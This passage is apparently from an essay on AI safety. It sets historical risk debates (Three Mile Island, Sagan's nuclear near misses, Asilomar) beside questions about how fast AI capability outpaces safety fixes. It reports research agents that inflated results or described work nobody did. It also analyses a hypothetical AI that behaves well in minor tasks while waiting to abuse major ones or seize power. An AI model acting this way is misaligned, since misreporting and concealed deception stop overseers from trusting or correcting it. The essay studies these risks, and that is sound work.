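Golden Dome, the missile shield that President Trump ordered in January 2025, has revived the question. The first stage is due by 2028 and will focus on defending against attacks by rogue states and surprise attacks on American leaders, according to the Arms Control Association's *Golden Dome to Defend Against Decapitation, Rogue Attacks* (2026). Flight tests of the space-based interceptors will not begin until 2027. DefenseScoop's *Initial Golden Dome tests focused on C2, software* (2026) quotes a general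 who said the design is based on "disaggregation", which sounds like the Eastport panel's advice. But Gopalaswamy and Dant, who support the programme, say in *Sensor-to-shooter is a decision, not a wire* (2026) that there will be no time for a person to decide on each shot. Successful flight tests would show that the interceptors work, but they would not answer Parnas's objection, because he never doubted that engineers could test parts of a system.

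### Industrial plants

Precautions against failure can themselves cause failures. The Office of Technology Assessment describes an early attempt to launch the space shuttle, which had four computers running the same flight program and a fifth running a different one as a backup. Twenty minutes before lift-off, the backup failed to synchronise with the other four, and NASA had to postpone the flight.

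In *Normal Accidents* (1984), the sociologist Charles Perrow blamed accidents of this sort on a combination of two features. A system has interactive complexity if its parts can affect one another in ways that operators don't expect and may not be able to see. It has tight coupling if trouble in one part spreads quickly to others, leaving people little time to think. In a system with both, he argued, small failures will sooner or later combine into a serious accident, however careful people are.

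His main example was the accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania on 28 March 1979. The pumps that supplied water to the steam generators stopped. Backup pumps started, but workers had left the valves on those pumps' lines closed after maintenance. A relief valve on the reactor's cooling system then opened, as it should have, but stuck open. A light on the control panel went out when the valve received the signal to close, and the operators took this to mean that it had closed. Another instrument made them think the reactor had too much water, so they cut back the emergency supply while water was still escaping. About half the core melted, though little radiation reached the public.

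Perrow thought organisations could cope with either complexity or tight coupling alone. A university is complex, but when something odd happens, people usually have weeks to work out what it was. A dam is tightly coupled, but its operators can understand it. Complexity is best handled by people on the spot who are free to investigate and improvise. Tight coupling leaves no time for that and requires everyone to follow a central plan exactly. Perrow didn't believe an organisation could work both ways at once, so each feature ruled out the best way of managing the other.

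Perrow thought that extra safety devices could not solve the problem, because they make a system more complex. In *Beyond Normal Accidents and High Reliability Organizations*, Dulac, Marais and Leveson (2011) describe a 1966 accident at the Fermi reactor in Michigan. A piece of zirconium that engineers had added for safety broke off and blocked the flow of coolant, and part of the core melted. Perrow concluded that people should abandon nuclear power and nuclear weapons.

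Calling an accident "inevitable" is a weaker claim than it sounds, because anything with a constant chance of happening each year will happen eventually. The World Nuclear Association counts three major accidents in 18,500 years of reactor operation, or about one per 6,200 reactor-years. With 440 reactors running, that would mean one major accident every 14 years on average. A country may reasonably accept that risk in exchange for electricity, but not if any one of those accidents might be irretrievable.

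In the 1980s, researchers at the University of California, Berkeley, including Todd La Porte and Karlene Roberts, studied organisations that ran hazardous, complicated operations with very few serious accidents. Their examples included air traffic control, electricity grids and flight operations on aircraft carriers. They called these high-reliability organisations and attributed their record to good training, backup systems, leaders who put safety first and a habit of learning from near misses. They also found an answer to Perrow's dilemma about authority. A carrier's crew normally follows a strict chain of command, but in an emergency decisions pass to whoever knows most about the problem, and even a junior sailor can stop a landing.

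The political scientist Scott Sagan, quoted in *High reliability organizations* (2019), described the school's assumption fairly. Its members believed that a well-designed organisation could make up for human weaknesses, not that people would be perfectly rational.

Dulac and colleagues object that these organisations don't have the features Perrow described. Air traffic controllers divide the sky into sectors, limit how aircraft pass between them and keep aircraft far enough apart to leave time to correct mistakes. In peacetime, a carrier can delay its flights or send them elsewhere. Even so, accidents are more common in carrier landings than in many other risky activities. On this account, air traffic control is safe because its designers deliberately kept it loosely coupled, as Perrow's theory would predict.

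But the same example weakens Perrow's advice to abandon some technologies. People chose to make air traffic loosely coupled, and they accepted that fewer planes would fit in the sky. Dulac and colleagues say that Perrow considered only one engineering remedy, adding backups, when engineers can often achieve the same basic purpose with a simpler design that has more slack. They also point out that a ship's lifeboats are useful even if nobody has predicted every way the ship could sink.

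Perrow's theory risks being circular because he had no scale for measuring complexity or coupling. A defender can decide after the fact that any safe system was loosely coupled. A fair test needs a system that everyone would classify the same way before looking at its safety record.

Sagan came close to such a test in *The Limits of Safety* (1993), a study of how the United States handled its nuclear weapons. This looked like a hard case for Perrow, because the armed forces had discipline, plenty of money and strong reasons to be careful, and no weapon had ever gone off by accident. Sagan searched the records for near misses and found many. Around midnight on 25 October 1962, during the Cuban missile crisis, a guard at a base in Duluth, Minnesota, shot at a figure climbing the fence, probably a bear, and raised the alarm for sabotage. Alarms then sounded at other bases in the region. At Volk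 Field in Wisconsin, a wiring error set off the signal for pilots to take off in fighters armed with nuclear weapons. An officer stopped them by driving onto the runway and flashing his headlights.

In another of Sagan's cases, the Air Force tried to prevent false alarms by keeping a B-52 bomber flying near its early-warning radar at Thule in Greenland. If the station went silent, the crew could say whether the Soviets had attacked it. On 21 January 1968, the bomber caught fire and crashed a few miles from the base with four hydrogen bombs on board. None produced a nuclear explosion. If one had, the station and the bomber might have gone silent together, as they would have in a Soviet attack, so the safeguard could have caused a convincing false alarm.

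Sagan judged that his evidence fitted Perrow's theory better than the high-reliability school's. A member of that school could answer that the officer did stop the fighters, and that we should expect near misses when safeguards work. Sagan's evidence is good evidence that safeguards can interact in ways nobody planned, even in a careful organisation. It is much weaker evidence of how likely any of these incidents was to start a war, which we would need to know to decide whether such a system is tolerable.

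### Recombinant DNA

Perrow put recombinant DNA in the same group as nuclear plants, though he wanted to restrict the research, not abolish it. Biologists had already restricted it themselves. In 1973, Stanley Cohen, Herbert Boyer and their colleagues showed that they could insert foreign DNA into *E. coli*, a bacterium that lives in the human gut, and that the bacterium copied the DNA as it multiplied. Paul Berg of Stanford had planned to put DNA from a monkey virus that causes tumours in rodents into *E. coli*, but postponed the experiment after other scientists objected. In July 1974, Berg and ten colleagues published a letter asking scientists everywhere to hold off on the experiments the group found most worrying. In February 1975, about 150 people, mostly biologists, met at the Asilomar conference centre in California to decide what to do next.

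Their concern came from the combination of novelty and the ability to reproduce. Chemists make new substances all the time, and they manage the uncertainty by starting with tiny amounts, which works because the amount doesn't grow. But a single bacterium can become billions overnight, and if it spreads outside the laboratory, there may be no way to get rid of it. The biochemist Erwin Chargaff wrote in 1976 that "you cannot recall a new form of life."

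The Asilomar participants proposed matching the precautions to the estimated risk of each experiment and putting off a few kinds of experiment, such as those using DNA from highly dangerous microbes. The US National Institutes of Health (NIH) turned this approach into detailed guidelines in June 1976, with four levels of physical containment ranging from ordinary good practice at an open bench to sealed cabinets in a laboratory with airlocks.

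They also required biological containment, which meant using bacteria that could not survive outside the laboratory. A strain qualified for the middle of the three levels if no more than about one bacterium in 100 million could survive or pass on its foreign DNA in natural conditions. Roy Curtiss and his team at the University of Alabama spent more than a year developing a strain that met the standard. It needed nutrients not available in the gut, so the bacteria would die if a researcher accidentally swallowed them. A strain like this makes an escape much less serious because the bacteria can't go on multiplying, whereas physical barriers only make an escape less likely.

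The guidelines had critics on both sides. Chargaff thought it was folly to use *E. coli* at all. The city council of Cambridge, Massachusetts, halted the riskier experiments at Harvard and MIT for several months while a panel of citizens studied the matter. James Watson, who had signed the 1974 letter, came to regard the whole episode as an overreaction.

Experiments settled much of the argument. Wallace Rowe, Malcolm Martin and their colleagues at the NIH inserted the DNA of polyoma, a virus that infects mice very easily, into *E. coli* and gave the bacteria to mice in a maximum-containment laboratory. They reported in 1979 that bacteria carrying a single copy of the virus's DNA infected no mice, whether eaten or injected. Some versions with two copies joined end to end could cause infection when injected, but far less readily than the virus itself. By then, infectious disease specialists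 had also concluded that the usual laboratory strain of *E. coli* was too weak to start an epidemic, even with foreign DNA in it.

The NIH began relaxing the guidelines at the start of 1979, and by the early 1980s most experiments were exempt or needed only the simplest precautions. In 1982, American regulators approved human insulin made by recombinant bacteria. Scientists have since done an enormous number of recombinant DNA experiments with light precautions, and no epidemic is known to have come from them. This record is better evidence of safety than the years under the strict rules, when the precautions might have prevented accidents. But it covers ordinary work with harmless bacteria. Biologists still argue about experiments that might make a dangerous virus spread more easily, and the concerns raised in 1975 still largely apply to that work.

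### Why the arguments fared differently

These cases are more useful for seeing what it takes to answer an argument from a combination of features than for judging how often such arguments are right. We can't use them to estimate that. There are only three, they are famous partly because the people who made the arguments were eminent, and one of the systems was never tested in the way that mattered.

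Biologists could answer their question with a small experiment. The polyoma study tested something close to the worst case in a setting where a bad result would have meant sick mice. Bacteria also behave the same way in a sealed laboratory as in an open one. Engineers could run small tests of missile defences too. According to the Office of Technology Assessment, tests of Safeguard, an earlier American system, took place at a Pacific range and involved firing one or two missiles at a time. But the failures that worried Parnas would appear only with thousands of objects in the sky and an enemy trying to confuse the computers, so small tests couldn't answer his argument. Nuclear plants are an intermediate case. Engineers can't test every combination of faults, but they learned a lot from Three Mile Island because the plant's neighbours and the rest of the industry survived it.

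Designers could also sometimes remove one of the features. Curtiss designed bacteria that could not multiply in the gut, and the designers of air traffic control built slack into it. In both cases people gave up some convenience or efficiency but kept what they wanted from the technology. The Eastport panel also proposed removing a feature, tight coordination, which might have made the software much simpler. But it could not remove the enemy, because a missile defence has no purpose without one.

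The same distinction applies to AI. In many jobs, restrictions on copying and access would make a system only slightly less useful, but strategic ability is harder to give up. An AI system that runs a company's negotiations or defends its network has to work out what other people expect and plan around it, which is most of what it would need to deceive its overseers. Carlsmith's specialised medical researcher would not need that ability, so for some purposes developers could leave it out, as Curtiss left out the ability to live in the gut.

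The strength of each claim also mattered. The scientists at Asilomar said only that nobody knew enough to rule out a serious risk, and they tied their precautions to estimates that experiments could change. When the evidence arrived, the NIH could relax the rules without admitting that the original caution had been foolish. Perrow's claim that accidents are inevitable gave him no comparable way to revise his advice as reactors improved. Parnas claimed that nobody could have justified confidence in the system before its first use, which would have been true even if the system had then worked.

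## Rapid capability change and whether lessons carry over

The results of the polyoma experiment came out four years after the Asilomar meeting and were still useful because *E. coli* had not changed. Similarly, Soviet engineers learned of the flaw in Chernobyl's control rods in 1983 and could have corrected it at any time before April 1986, because the reactors stayed the same. People die or lose money while waiting for a slow remedy, but in most fields it still works when it arrives.

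If AI systems improve fast enough, a remedy that researchers work out for one generation could be out of date before it is ready. Developers who face opaque, strategic systems and must avoid a serious failure depend heavily on what they learn from weaker systems first. Rapid change gives them less time to learn and makes the next system less like the one they studied.

### Time to fix and time to double

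Suppose researchers need a time T to find a fault in an AI system, develop a remedy and confirm that it works, and suppose capability doubles every D months. By the time the remedy is ready, capability has grown by a factor of

2^(T/D)

METR, a nonprofit that tests AI systems, measures capability by the length of the tasks a system can complete. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) found that this length doubles about every 3.6 months on tasks that mostly involve software. METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025) gave an earlier estimate of seven months, possibly falling to four months in 2024.

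| Time to find and fix a fault | Growth if capability doubles every 7 months | Growth if it doubles every 3.6 months |
|---|---|---|
| 1 month | 1.1 times | 1.2 times |
| 6 months | 1.8 times | 3.2 times |
| 1 year | 3.3 times | 10 times |
| 2 years | 11 times | 102 times |
| 3 years | 35 times | 1,024 times |

At the newer rate, a safety cycle that takes one year spans a tenfold change, and one that takes two years spans a hundredfold change. The eight weeks between Microsoft's patch and the WannaCry attack would allow growth of about 1.4 times, which might not matter much. Engineers knew about the flaw in Chernobyl's control rods for three years before the accident, which would be long enough for a thousandfold change.

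Whether a tenfold change matters depends on how far the remedy carries over. Let m be the increase in capability that a remedy can survive. Systems reach that level after D × log₂ m months, so the remedy has a useful life of

D × log₂ m − T

If T is one year and m is 10, the remedy's useful life is about zero, because systems outgrow it just as it becomes ready. If m is 100, its useful life is nearly a year. If m is 4, systems outgrow it after 7.2 months, almost five months before anyone can use it.

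Here too, a difference of degree can become one of kind. Developers can deal with faults one after another as long as the useful life is positive, even if they are sometimes late, but once it is negative, every remedy arrives too late for the systems that need it. Hiring more researchers to work on more faults in parallel doesn't help unless it also shortens T.

Doubling m, so that remedies carry over further, adds only one doubling time, or 3.6 months. Shortening T looks more promising. AI can help with that, but it can also speed up capabilities research. Suppose half of a one-year safety cycle is work that AI can do ten times faster, and the other half is waiting for results or for people to decide. The cycle falls to 6.6 months, which makes safety research nearly twice as fast. But if AI also halves the doubling time to 1.8 months, safety research still falls further behind, because capability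 grows almost thirteenfold during a cycle, compared with tenfold before.

A leading developer could also pause to work on safety. In MIRI's *AGI Ruin*, Yudkowsky guessed that two years after the first developer can destroy the world, five others will be able to as well. If he is right, the leading developer would have time for about two one-year cycles before its restraint stopped making much difference.

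### What a time horizon measures

A time horizon is the length of task that an AI system can complete with a given reliability. METR measures a task's length by how long it takes a human expert, so a system with an eight-hour horizon may finish an eight-hour task in minutes. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* gives horizons for 50% and 80% reliability, and the 3.6-month figure is for the 50% horizon.

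Kwa, West and colleagues introduced the measure in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025). They timed people with relevant expertise on a set of tasks, had AI models attempt the same tasks, and estimated the task length at which each model would succeed half the time. The best public models had a horizon of about an hour in March 2025 and up to 27 hours by November 2026, when they were tested on a newer and harder set of tasks.

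The growth rate seems more reliable than the horizons themselves. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) reworked the analysis to allow for uncertainty in the human times, some of which come from only a few attempts. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version. But a systematic error in the human times could make the horizons too high or too low by a factor of 2.3.

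Equal multiples of task length don't always represent equal progress either. In *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, Fithian (2026) found that tasks hardly get more difficult for AI as their length goes from 2 to 30 minutes. Going from 3 minutes to 30 was therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to five hours, though both are tenfold increases. Today's best models are well past the 2-to-30-minute range, so the trend exaggerates earlier progress more than recent progress.

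A time horizon is a poor measure of danger because it leaves out what a system is trying to do, what it can access and how good it is at tasks outside the test. A model with a long horizon in software might be harmless on an isolated computer, and one with a much shorter horizon might give a terrorist useful advice about a virus.

We also can't infer m from the measure. A tenfold longer horizon barely affects a rule that keeps a model away from the company's bank account, at least until the model can hack its way in. But it might ruin a safeguard that relies on a person reading everything the model has done, because there would be much more to read. The trend shows how quickly systems leave the range in which people have tested them, but people have to test each safeguard to find out whether it still works outside that range.

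### The Maginot Line

In his 2026 essay on irretrievability, Yudkowsky illustrates the problem with the Maginot Line, a chain of forts that France began building along its eastern border around 1929. French generals had learned a great deal from the First World War, and Yudkowsky thinks the forts would easily have held in that war. The generals left a weak stretch behind the Ardennes forest because they expected an invading army to need at least three days, and more likely a week, to get through, which would give French troops time to move up.

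Germany attacked on 10 May 1940. On the fourth day, its troops crossed the Meuse, on the far side of the forest. France signed an armistice six weeks after the invasion began.

Yudkowsky stresses that the German battalions came out of the forest one after another, so in principle the French could learn from each. But forts take years to build, and France had only days to respond. He adds that the generals' experience was part of the problem, because it gave them confidence in beliefs that were no longer true. They had also ignored war games suggesting that Germany might come through the Ardennes.

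Several readers objected to the essay's history. France built the forts partly to push a German attack north into the Low Countries, where French mobile troops could meet it, and the forts did this well. German forces then broke through between the forts and those troops and encircled the troops. This version supports the slightly different lesson that a safeguard can do exactly what its designers wanted and still leave people exposed somewhere else.

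War is also an odd example of a project likely to fail, because both sides get only one try and one of them usually wins. Being unable to undo a mistake makes it more serious, but doesn't by itself make it more likely. One reader asked whether an AI system that tried to seize power would face the same difficulty, since it might also get only one attempt. That is a fair point, but people who defeated one attempt might soon face another from a different system.

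The essay's central argument extends Yudkowsky and Soares's point that nobody can safely test a system by giving it a real chance to take over. Safe experiments differ from the critical case because the system has no such chance, and better design cannot remove that difference.

The difference is real, but it matters more for some faults than for others. A model that gives bad medical advice because it learned something false will give the same advice whether or not it could overpower anyone, so a safe experiment can reveal the problem. Such an experiment could miss a system that wants power and is waiting for an opportunity. Some readers therefore thought that much depends on how likely a misaligned system is to wait like this, since one that merely games its scores or behaves erratically might do damage that people can repair.

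Yudkowsky argues that the difference between harmless AI systems and superintelligence is large. He compares it with the difference between a test chamber and space, which caused Mars Observer to fail, and finds it absurd to think that the AI difference would be smaller.

It would probably change more, but the amount of change doesn't settle whether an AI system's good behaviour will survive. One leaking valve can destroy a spacecraft, and nobody knows whether good behaviour is that fragile. People's honesty often survives a move to a new job, where many conditions are different, but it sometimes doesn't survive a promotion.

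### The dispute over the first critical try

Paul Christiano, an alignment researcher who shares many of Yudkowsky's worries, replied to *AGI Ruin* in *Where I Agree and Disagree with Eliezer* (2022). He complained that Yudkowsky often conflates two claims. Christiano agrees that developers have to get alignment right on the first critical try, but he rejects the claim that they can't learn anything about alignment from experiments and failures before then. He expects researchers to learn a lot by trial and error, using much the same methods as any other field.

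Christiano thinks that needing alignment to work on the first critical try mainly makes the institutional problem harder. Engineers whose bridge keeps falling down have to fix the problem before they can sell the bridge, but an AI company can build a more powerful system without first solving alignment.

Yudkowsky denies making the claim Christiano rejects, and in the 2026 essay he calls the accusation a misrepresentation. *AGI Ruin* did say that developers can gather all sorts of information from weaker systems. Several readers concluded that the two sides actually disagree about how far lessons from weaker or safely tested systems hold for stronger ones. One reader compared the question to whether an artist will sell enough paintings to cover this month's rent, which can't be answered by pointing out that selling paintings brings in money. Another noted that a person can consistently believe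 both that experiments are extremely valuable and that developers won't do enough of them in time.

In terms of the model, they disagree about m. One reader complained that the essay gives no way to determine the amount. The replies don't give one either.

Yudkowsky explained in *AGI Ruin* that researchers might learn more before the critical try by deliberately producing, in weak systems, the problems they expect in strong ones. To be safe, they would need to foresee every dangerous problem, produce each one early and find solutions that still work when the real problem arrives, which he thought sounded "possibly kinda hard". He set this strict standard because he assumed that a single miss could be fatal. Researchers who foresaw only some of the problems would still be better prepared for those.

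Carlsmith's *On First Critical Tries in AI Alignment* (2024) takes a different approach and asks whether there has to be such a try at all. He ties the idea to the first point at which AI systems could take over if they tried, and he distinguishes several ways of getting there:

- A single system could take over without help from any other.
- A group of systems could take over by coordinating with one another.
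- Many systems could each grab some power at around the same time, without any coordination, and leave people with none.

Carlsmith thinks people could plausibly avoid ever putting a single system in that position, and should try to. He thinks the other situations are harder to avoid once capable AI agents do much of the world's work. The distinction is less reassuring if the agents are copies of one model, because they may be able to coordinate easily, and may all make the same choice even without coordinating.

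There could also be more than one critical try, because each new generation of AI might differ enough from the last to be dangerous in a new way. If each generation carried a 10% risk of an irretrievable failure, the chance of getting through 20 generations would be only 12%. If the risk started at 10% and halved each time, the chance of never failing would be about 81%, however many generations followed. Developers therefore have to learn enough from each try to reduce the risk quickly, even after surviving the first. Rapid change makes this harder because the next generation arrives sooner.

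### Why gradual change settles little

Even if AI improves gradually, lessons from earlier systems can become unreliable by the time developers act on them. Some people answer Yudkowsky by saying that progress will be gradual, so each system will be a good guide to the next. Suppose they are right, capability doubles every 3.6 months, and a lesson has a 90% chance of still holding after each doubling. If developers take 3.6 months to learn a lesson and act on it, the lesson is one doubling old and 90% reliable. If they take a year, it is 3.3 doublings old and about 70% reliable. If they take two years, it is about 50% reliable.

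Gradual growth in ability can also lead to a sudden change in what a system can achieve, just as a chain reaction starts to grow when k rises smoothly past 1. An army that grows slightly each year may lose every war until the year it becomes strong enough to win one, and observers who tracked only its size would see nothing unusual about that year.

But gradual change is also a problem for Yudkowsky's side. His argument works best for a system that judges its chances correctly and waits. Some of the first systems that want to take over might misjudge their chances, try too early and fail in public. People would then learn from a real attempt instead of an experiment. Gradual progress also gives developers more points at which they could stop. One reader of the essay thought it sensible to pause at about human level, where a mistake might produce something like a criminal gang instead of human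 extinction. The reader recognised that this would require a worldwide pause and correct judgement about where the dangerous level begins.

Another reader described the whole problem as one of control, in which a system drifts off course at one rate and its operators correct it at another. NASA lost Viking 1 when its operators could no longer correct it. On this view, whether the drift is smooth matters less than whether operators can correct it fast enough, which depends on how fast AI improves from here.

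### AI systems that do AI research

AI companies are openly working towards recursive self-improvement, which would shorten the doubling time and so could make even a fast safety cycle too slow. OpenAI's *Research acceleration: The view inside OpenAI* (September 2026) announced that the company had reached its goal of an automated "research intern", a system that carries out well-defined research tasks under human direction. The company aims to have an automated AI researcher by March 2028. OpenAI added that people still set its research priorities and that overall progress would probably be slower than its measures of coding and experiments suggest.

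OpenAI's *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier* (2026), published in November, gives more detailed figures. In October, the company's AI agents independently completed an estimated 46% of the research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23% in March. Success varied widely by type of task. Udinmwen (2026), in *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks*, reports that the agents succeeded at 79% of the tasks that involved monitoring training runs but failed at 75% of those that involved writing code to run finished models.

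METR defines a time horizon as the length of tasks at which a model succeeds about half the time, so a success rate of about half on tasks of two to four hours corresponds to a horizon of two to four hours. METR's figure for the best public models was up to 27 hours. These figures are not strictly comparable, but the roughly tenfold gap suggests that performance on tasks with checkable answers overstates what agents can do in everyday research.

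The evidence of a speed-up is stronger at Anthropic, which develops the Claude models. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) summarises an investigation by METR, which estimated that the company's AI capabilities were advancing about twice as fast as they had between March 2024 and October 2025, with a plausible range of about 1.3 to 3 times. METR thought that AI's contribution to the research probably explained most of the increase, and it saw no bottleneck that would prevent a further increase.

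METR had unusually good access to internal data, but outsiders can't check much of its reasoning. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative because, Anthropic said, it could help other AI developers move faster. METR also acknowledges that much of this evidence has several plausible interpretations.

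Tests of open-ended research point the other way. For *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, part of a project called CRUX, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) gave agents running on Claude Opus 4.8 the central questions of two unpublished AI papers. Each agent had six days, $3,000 of AI use and extra computing power for experiments. The original authors then reviewed the agents' papers as they would for a leading conference and gave one 2 out of 6 and the other 1, both clear rejections.

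The agents did the engineering well. They ran hundreds of experiments and fixed nearly every technical problem, although nine of the eleven collaborators who answered the question beforehand had expected them to get stuck on errors they couldn't resolve. Their first ideas resembled the original authors' ideas, but they dropped them after weak tests on small datasets. One agent that had planned about 42 hours of exploration settled on a method after five. When AI reviewers criticised the drafts, the agents added caveats instead of rethinking the research. Both finished with more than half of their AI budget unspent.

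Two papers are a small sample, and the reviewers knew that an AI had written them. In their newsletter, AI as Normal Technology, Narayanan and Kapoor acknowledge that they are known for doubting explosive progress and that this could influence how they do the research. But they brought in collaborators who disagreed with them, and repeating one experiment with an OpenAI model produced similar failures. The papers also appear to have been bad enough for even a sympathetic reviewer to reject.

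Other tests had similar results. Owen and Bye (2026), in *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?*, asked two leading models to invent a training method as good as one in a recent paper the models had not seen. The better attempt achieved 15% of the paper's improvement after an adjustment for speed. Welleck (2026), in *Into the Unknown*, had nine agents write 135 papers following up on the work of scientists at American national laboratories. None met all of the scientists' conditions, and 114 failed an integrity check, most often because they described work that nobody had done or gave numbers that contradicted the agents' own records. Owen and Bye also found that both models inflated their results, whereas Kirgis and colleagues found no significant cheating of this kind. When agents misreport, people have to check everything, which uses up much of the time the agents save.

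These results may all date quickly. Owen and Bye say progress on their task has been exceptionally fast, and the CRUX agents used models from the middle of 2026. If agents improved at open-ended research as fast as they have on METR's software tasks, the best agents' horizon would have more than doubled by December. In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) doubt that agents are improving that fast at open-ended research. They see a "growing chasm" between tasks with checkable answers and open-ended ones, and they plan to repeat the CRUX tests regularly.

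The speed-up at Anthropic and the failures in CRUX can both be real. If AI speeds up a fraction f of research by a factor s and leaves the rest alone, the overall speed-up is

1 / (1 − f + f/s)

Narayanan and Kapoor use Amdahl's law to argue that slow steps will limit progress. If AI does half of the work a hundred times faster, research as a whole goes only about twice as fast. That matches METR's estimate, though other combinations of share and speed would too. If agents then learned to do 90% of the work at that speed, research would go about nine times as fast. So a twofold speed-up could be close to the ceiling or an early stage of a much larger speed-up, depending on whether agents learn to do the open-ended part.

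Even full automation might not lead to an explosion. Davidson (2026), in *Updates from METR report*, describes a loop in which better AI supplies more research labour, which adds to total research effort, which produces better AI. Suppose each gain in capability leads to a further gain g times as large. The gains keep growing if g is above 1, but if g is below 1 they shrink each time round and add up to a finite total, like the neutrons in a reactor with k below 1. Davidson takes METR's findings as strong evidence that full automation is coming sooner than he had thought, but only moderate evidence that an explosion would follow. One objection is that a shortage of computing power would prevent research from speeding up. Research has already sped up without running short, which rules out the strongest versions of this objection, but he thinks a shortage could still slow it later.

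Which kinds of research speed up first also matters for alignment. METR asked AI models to design new tests of AI systems, and its staff did not consider any of the designs useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). Much of the work on making systems more capable has a score to improve, while designing a test for deception takes judgement that agents still lack. If that pattern continues, AI will shorten the doubling time before it much reduces the time needed to find and fix faults. With a doubling time of 1.8 months and safety work no faster than before, a one-year cycle of finding and fixing faults would span a hundredfold change.

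## The normal-technology view that the differences are of degree

Narayanan and Kapoor worry much less than Yudkowsky and Soares about AI capabilities advancing faster than safety research. In their April 2025 essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, they accept that capabilities will probably keep increasing indefinitely. But they think a more capable model does little good or harm until people use it, and they expect AI to take decades to transform society.

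### Slow deployment

"AI as Normal Technology" divides the spread of a technology into four stages. Researchers invent a method, companies build products with it, people decide to use the products, and organisations then rearrange their work around them. AI can speed up the first stage without much effect on the last. Factory owners, for example, gained little from electric power at first. The gains came nearly forty years after Edison opened his first central power station, and only after owners had redesigned their buildings around production lines and changed how they hired and trained workers.

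Progress is also slower where mistakes are dangerous. AlphaZero, a game-playing program, needed only hours of play against itself to become better at chess than any human. Self-driving cars also improve with practice, but they took more than two decades to develop because engineers had to make each version safe enough before letting it gather more experience on the road.

*AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology* (2025) is a reply from the AI Futures Project, the group behind *AI 2027*, a scenario in which AI systems soon take over AI research. The group thinks the most aggressive users set the pace of adoption. It cites a survey in which the share of legal professionals using AI rose from 19% to 79% in a year, and notes that many doctors consult ChatGPT without waiting for their hospitals to approve it. It also points out that a teenager can learn to drive in a few months, so self-driving cars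 may have taken so long because current AI needs far more data than people do, which could change.

Narayanan and Kapoor (2025), in *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology*, answer that many people who have access to AI hardly use it. ChatGPT had offered "thinking" models, which reason at length before they answer, for almost a year before even 1% of its users chose one on a typical day. The two sides cite very different figures for doctors. In one survey, about 12% of doctors said in 2024 that they asked a chatbot for a second opinion on a diagnosis. The AI Futures Project prefers a study from around the same time in which 76% of doctors used ChatGPT for clinical decisions. Presumably the researchers asked different doctors or different questions.

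AI's effects on the economy depend heavily on average use, but one careless user may be enough to cause a disaster. Suppose 1,000 organisations have a system that could do irretrievable harm in careless hands, and each independently has a 99.9% chance of being careful enough. The chance that all are careful enough is only about 37%. Slow adoption is therefore better evidence that jobs will change gradually than that nobody will make a fatal mistake.

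The users who matter most may also adopt AI the fastest. The AI Futures Project's scenario depends mainly on AI companies, governments and armed forces. AI companies can use a new model in their own research as soon as it works, so the usual delays in adoption barely apply to the use that could speed up AI progress. Narayanan and Kapoor leave military AI out of their essay because they think it needs a separate analysis.

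### Minor tasks first

Narayanan and Kapoor expect organisations to try an AI system on minor tasks before trusting it with major ones. Their example is a robot told to get paperclips from the shop as quickly as possible. If the robot ignored traffic laws or stole the paperclips, its owners would shut it down and redesign it long before anyone let it run a factory. A system that takes instructions too literally would therefore never get the chance to do so on a large scale.

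Narayanan and Kapoor explain why hospitals are cautious with an example that also shows how such a trial can go wrong. Epic, a hospital software company, sold a tool for predicting sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The tool did well in the company's tests but missed two thirds of the cases in hospitals. It relied partly on whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics for sepsis, and in real use that information came too late to help. A system can therefore pass a trial and fail at the real job without any intention to deceive.

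The AI Futures Project doubts that companies will be careful enough to hold such trials. In 2025 the social network X released an update to its chatbot, Grok, which then called itself "MechaHitler" and spent hours posting abuse. X took it down briefly, and after it came back, millions of people kept asking it factual questions. Here a company skipped the trial, though Grok's behaviour was so blatant that people noticed it within hours.

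A careful company would have a harder problem. A good record in minor tasks is evidence about major ones only if the system behaves the same way when the stakes rise. Suppose a company thinks that a new system is one of three things:

- sound, with a probability of 89%
- careless, with a probability of 10%, in which case it makes a serious mistake in one task out of 100
- waiting, with a probability of 1%, in which case it behaves perfectly in minor tasks and would abuse a major one.

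The company gives it 500 minor tasks and sees no serious mistakes. A careless system would manage that with a probability of 0.99⁵⁰⁰, or about 0.0066. The chance that the system is careless therefore falls from 10% to

(0.10 × 0.0066) / (0.89 + 0.10 × 0.0066 + 0.01) ≈ 0.07%

But the chance that the system is waiting rises from 1% to 1.1%, because a waiting system was certain to pass. The trial removes more than 99% of the risk from carelessness but none of the risk from waiting, and another 5,000 tasks would not reduce the risk from waiting either.

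The result is different if a waiting system sometimes gives itself away. If it does so in one minor task out of 1,000, the chance that the system is waiting falls to about 0.7% after 500 clean tasks and to less than 0.01% after 5,000. Trying systems on minor tasks should therefore work well against clumsy deceivers, which people will probably encounter first. It would fail against a system that never slipped, and the two sides disagree about whether developers would catch such a system in some other way.

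### Deception as an engineering problem

Narayanan and Kapoor accept that researchers have already observed some deception in leading AI models, but they call it "a mere engineering problem, albeit an important one". Developers can look for deception before and after releasing a model, and can examine its internals. As AI improves, it also gets better at detecting deception by other AI systems.

They add that the advantage of looking inside depends on how developers design the system and how much they invest in interpretability. That is a large condition, because current models are so opaque. *AI is Not Normal Technology* (2026), a critical essay, replies that models mostly become harder to interpret as they become more capable, while people keep giving them more access. Its author hopes the problem has an engineering solution but isn't sure.

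Calling something an engineering problem doesn't show that known engineering can solve it. Parnas's case against missile-defence software, for example, was also about an engineering problem. Narayanan and Kapoor have a better reason for optimism because they don't rely on catching every deceptive system.

### Defences outside the model

Narayanan and Kapoor describe two steps to disaster. First, AI systems become more capable and so gain more power, meaning the ability to change the world around them. Then people lose control of them. Most alignment researchers assume that very capable systems will gain power, so they try to make sure these systems use it well. Narayanan and Kapoor would rather keep the systems from gaining that power.

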